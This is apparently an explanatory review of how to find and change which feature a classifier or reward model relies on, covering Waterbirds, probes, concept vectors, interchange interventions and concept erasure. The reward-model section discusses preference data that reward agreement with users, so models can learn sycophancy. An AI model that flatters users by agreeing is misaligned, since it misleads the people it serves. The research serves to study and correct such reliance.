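# Using a model's internal representations to find and change which feature it relies on

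## The problem: two features that agree in training

Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs used to study classifiers that depend on the wrong part of their input. The classifier must label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. Most of the training images show landbirds in front of a forest and waterbirds in front of a lake or the sea, so a classifier can label nearly all of them correctly using either the bird or the background. The bird is the intended feature, the property the designers want the decision to depend on. The background is a correlated feature, which usually matches the intended feature in training but should not determine the decision.

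Medicine has more serious cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia detectors that relied on the metal tokens particular hospitals leave in their X-rays. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to find out which feature a model relies on by examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and then to make it rely on the intended feature instead. It is still unclear how far these methods can be trusted when the same numbers carry both features.

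### What a training score leaves open

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the opposite one. The mismatched images are conflict examples, inputs on which the two features point to different answers. About 240 of the 4,795 training images are mismatched, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land.

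A classifier that used only the background would therefore score 95% in training. To detect this, Sagawa and colleagues divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of label and background, and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four. They measured it on a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The worst-group accuracy of a classifier that used only the background would be 0%.

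Three versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained differently and had similar average test accuracy (weighted to the training mix) but very different worst-group accuracy. The version trained until it fitted the data completely averaged 97.3%, with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. With a strong penalty on large weights, the average was 95.7% and the worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. After a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

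Splitting the *training* score by group does not reveal the problem. The first of these networks classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group. A network of that size can fit 56 exceptions without learning anything about birds that carries over to new birds.

Without the conflict examples, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. This is perfect confounding. Two error-free classifiers, one using only the bird and the other only the background, would give the same output on every training image, so any loss computed from outputs and labels would be the same for both. A held-out test set drawn in the same way has no conflict examples either, so they would score the same on it too.

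D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for the general case, in which a training procedure could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. Something other than the labels, such as the architecture or the starting weights, then determines which predictor it returns. They changed only arbitrary choices like the random seed in image, medical and language systems, and found that networks with matching held-out scores performed differently on tests of specific behaviour.

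A network can favor one feature even when the labels give it no reason to. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a pretrained image network in the ordinary way on a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, and it reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues got 38.4% from a ResNet-50 on their own perfectly confounded version, compared with 91.9% when they balanced the backgrounds. Both networks relied heavily on the background, but not entirely, since that would have given 0% worst-group accuracy.

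Waterbirds is a mild case in one respect, because the bird alone determines the label and a classifier can ignore the background without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this may not be true of the ink marks. A doctor's judgement may rest on information that is not in the photograph, and then the most accurate predictor on data from that clinic has to use the ink. Waterbirds is also an easy benchmark. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) object that it has only two classes, each tied to one background, and that an existing method had already reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy on it. Their replacement has about 152,000 generated images of four dog breeds in six settings, and the pairings of breed and setting change at test time. None of the methods they tried got above 70% on its hardest split with a ResNet-50, so a good result on Waterbirds is rather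 weak evidence that a method will work on harder images.

### The same ambiguity in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers use the score to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the usual recipe: crowd workers, or more recently other AI systems, compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the network learns to predict those choices. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a probability:

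P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect.

The comparisons leave more than that constant undetermined. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons. A spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If the better answer in every pair were also the longer one, a reward for quality and a reward for length would predict the same choices. The same problem would arise if the better answer always agreed more with the user.

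Real preference data are far less extreme than that. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940. Length is also partly a by-product of what the designers want. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) has more short texts among its rejected answers, but cautions that longer answers often contain more useful information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly notes that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones.

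The evidence on agreement is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses in three preference datasets by how far they validated the user's claims. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena,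 a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

Even in the 10.6-point dataset, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in only about 59% of pairs, excluding ties, whereas the background matches the bird in 95% of Waterbirds images. The dataset therefore contains many conflict examples. But agreement sometimes deserves its reward, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even when agreement is rewarded for good reasons, a model may still learn a broader link between agreement and reward.

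### Encoded, relied on, open to change

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer is called the activation, z. The part of the model after that layer is the readout, which turns z into a class score or a reward. In the Waterbirds experiment of Fel and colleagues, an image network called DINOv2 turns each photograph into 384 numbers, and a small readout turns those into a class. Reward models have the same two parts. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses the final-layer activation at the response's last token (a word or part of a word), which a "reward head" converts to a score.

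The activation z is a list of 384 numbers, or a point in a 384-dimensional space. A feature may correspond to a direction in that space, given by a vector v of length 1. The inner product ⟨z, v⟩ measures how far z lies along that direction. To find a direction for the background, Fel and colleagues took 64 birds, showed each on land and on water, and averaged the differences between the two activations. Both images in a pair show the same bird, so its identity cancels out when one activation is subtracted from the other.

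With these terms, three questions that a single accuracy figure runs together come apart.

A feature is *encoded* if some reader can recover it from the activations, z. This depends only on z, so the readout may or may not use an encoded feature.

*Reliance* is how much the model's output would change if only that feature changed. It depends on the readout as well as on what the model represents. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender but still give the same score when only the gender changes.

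Whether we can change which feature a model relies on depends partly on whether the model encodes the intended feature at all. If it does, a new readout may be enough.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can encode a feature but fail to use it. Their network with 38.4% worst-group accuracy was trained without any conflict examples. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had encoded information about the birds, but the background had been overriding it, so retraining only the last layer, which they went on to propose, had a chance of working. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, before Waterbirds, so some of this information may have come from there.

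The intended feature cannot always be recovered well from a model's activations. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a smaller network, without pretraining, on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder object, the intended feature, in the bottom half. When the digit perfectly predicted the object in training, the network relied on the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations could still identify the object well when the choice was between coats and dresses, but did poorly with cars and trucks, the hardest pairing.

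Two features can be entangled in two ways. They are *statistically* entangled when they tend to occur together in the data, as when photographs of waterbirds usually show water. A balanced set of photographs would remove this correlation even if the network stayed the same. They are *geometrically* entangled when the network's directions for them are not perpendicular. Suppose that in some reward model the directions for length and thoroughness meet at an angle of 60 degrees. Moving an activation one unit along the length direction then also moves it half a unit along the thoroughness direction, since cos 60° = 0.5. This happens even on test data in which length and thoroughness are unrelated, because the angle is a property of the network.

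### A model with two features

A toy case small enough to calculate by hand makes the ambiguity exact. Let the intended feature c and the correlated feature b each be +1 or −1, and let the correct label be c. For Waterbirds, c = +1 could mean a waterbird and b = +1 a water background. The activation has two coordinates:

z = c·e1 + b·e2 + noise

The directions e1 and e2 are perpendicular and of length 1, so there is no geometric entanglement. The noise in each coordinate is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The statistical entanglement depends on how often b equals c. If b always equals c, the two features are perfectly confounded.

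Adding the two features together is a simplification, but Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in a real network, whose class scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Real activations have hundreds of coordinates and may encode a feature along a curve or in several dimensions. Failure in this simpler model therefore counts heavily against a method, but a method that works here may still fail on a real network.

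A readout can answer with the sign of the coordinate along e1, the coordinate along e2, or the sum of the two. When b = c, the coordinate along e1 is c plus noise. Its sign is wrong only if the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so this readout is right 97.7% of the time. The same is true for e2. The sum has a signal of 2c, and its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.71 because independent errors partly cancel, so it is right 99.8% of the time.

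| Readout | Accuracy when b = c | Accuracy on conflict examples | Average if b = c in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 (intended feature) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| e2 (correlated feature) | 97.7% | 2.3% | 93.0% |
| e1 + e2 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 97.3% |

On conflict examples, the e1 readout is unaffected and the e2 readout is nearly always wrong. The sum readout is right about half the time, because the two signals cancel and leave only noise.

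Under perfect confounding, e1 and e2 predict the training labels equally well, but their sum predicts them better than either alone. A procedure that optimizes only training accuracy therefore favors mixing in the correlated feature. A few training examples where the features conflict are enough to remove the sum's advantage. The sum and the intended readout score equally at about 96% agreement, and at 95% the intended readout is ahead by less than half a point.

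The model also shows algebraically how encoding differs from reliance. A linear readout has the form s(z) = w1·z1 + w2·z2, where z1 and z2 are the coordinates of z. Changing b from −1 to +1, with c and the noise held fixed, changes the output by 2·w2, so the readout relies on b exactly to the extent that w2 differs from zero. But b can still be recovered from z2 with 97.7% accuracy, whatever the value of w2.

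## From reading a feature to testing whether it is used, 2016 to 2021

In the two-coordinate model, we know which coordinate holds the background and how much weight the readout gives it, but in a trained network we know neither. Researchers first looked for ways to identify what the activations encode, and only later for ways to test what the readout uses.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed reading a network layer by layer with small classifiers that they called probes. To build a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it and records the activation z at one layer. The probe then predicts the label from z alone:

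probabilities = softmax(Wz + a)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training the probe adjusts W and a but does not change the network, so Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. The labels can describe any property of the input. On Waterbirds, one probe could predict the type of bird and another the background from the same activations.

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet. A probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error fell at almost every layer and reached 31% near the output. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because each layer computes only from what came before it, but they can present that information in a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed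 as hexadecimal code, which contains everything in the picture, though a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a feature, and a more flexible classifier may succeed where the probe fails.

A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before training, when their weights were still random.

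### Checking what the probe itself has learned

A probe has its own weights and labelled examples, so it may learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own learning. Their probes took the activation that ELMo, a language model, computes for each word in a sentence and predicted the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags.

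For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag every time the word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, for example. The tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can do well only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

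| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but was far better at memorizing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, left the large probe's selectivity at about 4. The control also cast doubt on a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that probes can identify individual words more easily there.

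High accuracy on a control task is not always due to the probe, because an activation that identifies a word already contains what the probe needs to look up the word's random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task and would have counted as the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that how to apply them to whole sentences is less clear.

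Researchers can still adapt the idea when they know what a probe might be exploiting. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), experimenters copy activations from a language model's written reasoning into another run, which is called patching, and probes predict which activations will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes are therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes score higher than the control probes by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. Position therefore can't fully explain the real probes' scores, though the experimenters had to suspect position before they could design this control.

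None of these controls involves the readout, so a background probe could pass all of them on a Waterbirds network whose readout gave the background no weight.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, brought the readout into the measurement. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter to an image network's "zebra" score. Their method has four steps:

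1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Sometimes 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. Record the activations of both sets at one layer and fit a linear classifier to separate them. The vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side is the *concept activation vector*.
3. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score h rises as its activation moves along v. This is the directional derivative S = ∇h(z) · v.
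4. Count the zebra pictures for which S is positive and divide by the number of zebra pictures.

The result is a sensitivity score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for stripes would mean that a small step in the striped direction raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

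They also built a dataset that let them check the answer. It contained pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and they trained four networks on it with different proportions of wrong captions. When every caption was right, either the picture or the caption was enough to identify the class. To see which one a network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the sensitivity score for the picture.

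Fifty people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. They picked the more important of the two features 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The comparison favors concept vectors, but the test was small, with four networks and results reported for two classes.

The score helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. The network's output for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more advanced disease. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted wanted to tell the model to give this aneurysm less importance for the mild grade.

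The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so it does not measure how strongly the model relies on the feature. In the two-coordinate model, the derivative along the background direction is the readout's weight w2 for every input, so the score is 1 for any positive w2, whether 0.001 or 10. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the derivative instead. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small step, and a readout with several layers may respond quite differently to a large one, such as replacing a lake with a forest.

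### Which of two predictive features a network keeps

Reading a network's representations before and after training can show what happens to two features that predict the same label. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In some training sets, two of these properties were perfectly correlated, so either was enough to classify every image.

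Linear probes could read colour, shape and texture from untrained networks, colour most easily and texture least. The order stayed the same after training on data in which two of these properties each perfectly predicted the label. With shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly readable after training and shape much less so. In some layers of AlexNet, an older image network, shape was even harder to read than before training. With shape and texture, shape was likewise easier to read than texture.

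A network can also rely on an easy feature when a harder one predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 zeros and ones containing two features. A linear classifier could extract the easy one from the input, but the hard one required an exclusive-or, a rule about combinations of bits that no linear classifier can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They measured reliance by testing the network on data in which one of the features no longer predicted the label. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

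Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better. So finding an easy correlated feature in the activations is poor evidence that the model relies on it. If the intended feature is the hard one, training may leave too little of it for a new readout to use, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with cars and trucks. Hermann and Lampinen's tasks were small and synthetic, and they call for tests in broader settings.

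Later experiments, posted on an internet forum, tried to rank features of text by how readily a classifier adopts them. The experimenters used 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and whether a reply goes along with a user's mistake. They trained classifiers on data in which two features were perfectly confounded, such as Spanish code against English prose, then tested them on examples where the features conflicted, Spanish prose and English code. They used the results to give each feature a strength rating, much like a chess rating. The difference between two features' ratings predicts which one a classifier will follow and by how much.

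On pairs left out of the calculation, the ratings predicted the winner 96.5% of the time for linear probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of the whole language model. But the two methods needed separate ratings, whose rank correlation was only 0.63. Many features, especially artificial marks such as a random string inserted once, were much stronger under fine-tuning than expected from their effect on the activations. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features.

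For probes, strength was mostly a matter of how far a feature moves the average activation, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that switching from English to Spanish moves the average activation by a vector p, and switching from prose to code moves it by q. The two training classes then differ by p + q, and a simple probe scores activations along that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at (p − q)/2, so its score is

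½(p − q) · (p + q) = ½(|p|² − |q|²)

If language moves the activations further than code does, the score is positive and the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. The score does not depend on the angle between p and q. In the two-coordinate model, p and q have the same length, so the score is zero, which is why the sum readout was right on only half of the conflict examples.

AI agents carried out most of this work, and the human author thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions was wrong. If the ratings do agree only loosely, a probe's preference between two features is a poor predictor of what the whole model would learn from the same data.

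### Encoded but unused

Belinkov's review gives the general argument against inferring from a probe that a model uses a feature. The probe is trained after the model, on a different task and from the model's frozen activations, so the probe's accuracy does not depend on how the model itself uses those activations.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested the inference with training sets in which a grammatical property, such as verb tense or subject number, had the same value in every example. The property therefore could not help a model with its task. Probes still recovered it from these models about as well as from models whose task required it. This remained true when the models learned their word representations from scratch, so pretrained word vectors cannot be the only explanation.

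Classifier outputs can be just as misleading. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied classifiers for 40 attributes of celebrity faces. The classifiers shared every layer except the last, so they had the same activations and differed only in their readouts. Cohen and colleagues used a separate network that compresses and reconstructs images to alter each face until one classifier's prediction fell, then ran the other classifiers on the altered face.

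For two pairs of facial attributes, correlation gave the wrong impression of what the classifiers were using. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the training labels and the predictions, yet changing one prediction had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in both, but altering a face for one attribute considerably changed the prediction for the other.

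Early interventions on activations also had mixed results. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it was using the information the probe had found. Amnesic probing removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model performs. Removing some easily readable properties made little difference. A probe can therefore find a feature whether or not the model uses it, and an intervention is needed to determine which is the case.

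### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention changes one feature inside the network while leaving the rest of the activation as it was. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, replaces the part of the base's activation that holds the feature with the same part of the source's activation, and lets the readout finish the computation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses these swaps to test whether a network works like a simpler algorithm that people can understand, by comparing the network's output after each swap with the output the algorithm predicts.

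The two-coordinate model shows how this measures reliance. Ignoring noise, suppose the base is a waterbird on water, with activation (1, 1), and the source is a landbird on land, with activation (−1, −1). Replacing only the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, −1), the activation of a waterbird on land. If the classifier works as the designers intend, it should still output "waterbird".

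The e1 readout gives a score of 1 and passes. The e2 readout gives −1, so its output is "landbird". The sum readout gives 0, so with noise added its output would be each label about half the time. Repeating the test over many pairs gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The swap creates the conflict inside the network, and neither photograph is a conflict example, so in principle the test works even under perfect confounding. But here we knew in advance that the second coordinate represented the background. In a real network someone has to find the background direction, and a direction estimated from confounded data may also contain some information about the bird.

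*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same swaps to train a network so that its internal structure matches a chosen algorithm.

### Learning what to swap

Early interchange interventions swapped whole units of the network, on the assumption that each variable has its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which this assumption hides a correct explanation. Their network receives two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

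h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The two units, h1 and h2, together are the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, which is correct for all four possible inputs.

The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If h1 stood for x1, replacing it with the source's value should make both inputs count as 1 and change the output to "true". The base has h1 = −0.34 and h2 = 0.94, and the source has h1 = 0.60. After the swap, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still "false". The network does represent x1 separately, because rotating the hidden activation back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 exactly. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, for a total of 0.08, which changes the output to "true".

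Distributed alignment search, the method of Geiger and colleagues, learns the rotation. The experimenter chooses an algorithm, one of its variables and the number of dimensions to swap. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the output expected if that variable took its value from the source. The method rotates both activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the expected one, while the network's own weights stay fixed. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, each swap is

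z_new = z_base + V Vᵀ (z_source − z_base)

Experimenters then test the learned subspace on new pairs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the search with different numbers of dimensions and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of the search that also learns the number of dimensions.

Geiger and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on two tasks. In the first, a network judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal, and the search found a separate representation of whether the objects in each pair were equal. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. The search found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer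 inspection showed that, despite the perfect score, the subspace stored the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that the method assumes a rotation with a low enough error is sufficient evidence that the model implements the algorithm. This assumption matters a good deal when testing whether a model relies on a correlated feature. An experimenter who suspects that a classifier uses the background would train the search to find a direction that changes the answer when swapped. In an activation with hundreds of coordinates, the search might find such a direction even if the classifier doesn't normally use the background.

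### The dispute over illusory subspaces

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen by combining two directions. One varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and the other can affect the output but does not normally vary with the feature.

Suppose one coordinate, u, is +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land, and the readout gives it no weight. Another coordinate, d, has a weight of 1 in the readout but stays at 0 whatever the background. This classifier does not rely on the background. Now take a base on land, with (u, d) = (−1, 0), and a source showing the same bird on water, with (1, 0):

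| What the experimenter swaps | New (u, d) | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |

The source and base differ by √2 along the diagonal, entirely because they differ in u. The swap adds this difference along the diagonal, which raises d from 0 to 1. The output changes as if the classifier had responded to the background, but the change comes through d, which the background does not normally affect. A search that ranks directions only by their effect on the output would rank the diagonal above u and d.

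Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", where the model has to pick the name that appears only once. Using distributed alignment search, they found a single direction in one of the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work on the same task had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing. An MLP layer has many hidden units and compresses their activations before passing them on, so many directions have no effect on what follows. They also found a direction for the same positions in the *residual stream*, which carries information between layers. Further experiments supported this direction, and they consider that location less prone to the illusion.

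The result could also mean that the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the feature and normally cancel each other, so that swapping one exposes a real effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it unlikely, because by their analysis almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, including explanations that its proponents accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but say the examples have advanced the field.

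The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but it does not refute the arithmetic in the table. A successful swap along a learned direction shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the feature normally changes it that way. The swap also produced the activation (0, 1), which no photograph in the example would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats such departures from normal activations as a separate problem.

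A swap can also leave the output unchanged even when the model uses the feature. Makelov and colleagues point out that the model may hold the same feature in a second place, or that a normally inactive part may take over after the swap.

The last row of the table suggests a way to check a direction learned from a classifier that may rely on the background. The direction is suspect if intervening on it changes the answer but replacing the whole activation does not. This check works only if the base and source images show the same bird on different backgrounds. Experimenters can make such pairs for Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes, but a perfectly confounded set of ordinary photographs contains none.

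## Removing a concept from the activations, 2018 to 2026

*Concept erasure* changes a model's activations so that a chosen class of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, can no longer recover a feature from them. It needs only examples labelled with the feature, not matched pairs of images. An experimenter can then check whether the model behaves differently without the feature, or train a new readout that cannot use it. Both uses require that the feature has actually been removed, which is hard to check.

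### Training against an adversary

Early methods removed the feature while training the network. They added an adversary, a small classifier that predicts the unwanted feature from the activation z. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the feature better, and adjusts the layers before it to make those predictions worse while keeping the network accurate on its main task. A *gradient-reversal layer* between the two lets a single training procedure do both. It passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so updates to the earlier layers that would have helped the adversary hurt it instead. λ sets the strength of this effect.

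Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. In one experiment, the network predicted whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the unwanted feature was the author's race, estimated from location and wording. Race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, and a random guess about either was right half the time. Even so, a classifier trained on the activations of an ordinary network identified race correctly 64.5% of the time.

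Elazar and Goldberg trained a network alongside an adversary, which was trained to predict race from the network's activations. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the network had never processed. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the adversary's accuracy was also near 50%, while new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%. An adversary's failure therefore shows only that this particular adversary, with its current weights, can't predict the attribute from the activations.

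Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, a fresh classifier recovered race 60.6% of the time after ordinary adversarial training, and enlarging the adversary raised that figure. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that erasure has to be checked with a classifier that was not used in it.

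### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, left the network's weights alone and edited its activations instead. For a concept with two values, their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations. Let v be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary.
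2. Remove that direction from every activation: z_new = z − ⟨z, v⟩v.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and repeat, until no probe does better than always guessing the more common value.

After step 2, the probe gives every input the same score. The method is named after the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors the probe maps to zero. One round is rarely enough, because other directions may also carry part of the concept. Each round removes one dimension from the activations.

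Ravfogel and colleagues tried removing gender from GloVe, a set of word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly at first, but was right only 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds of learning and removing directions. Removing ten learned directions cut the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%. A network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time after all 35 rounds, but Ravfogel and colleagues had claimed protection only against linear classifiers.

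They also used the method to retrain a readout that predicts profession from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The data were about 393,000 short biographies covering 28 professions. They measured bias by how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women, combined over all professions. Erasing gender and retraining the readout reduced this gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy fell more on tweets when race and sentiment were correlated. When one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, it fell from 84% to 67%, an early sign that erasing one feature can damage another.

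Most of INLP's rounds may have been unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed a single direction, the difference of means, from word vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less, although INLP did better on one standard test of biased associations.

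### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why removing one direction can be enough to remove a concept. They proved that no linear classifier can detect a concept from the activations if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept.

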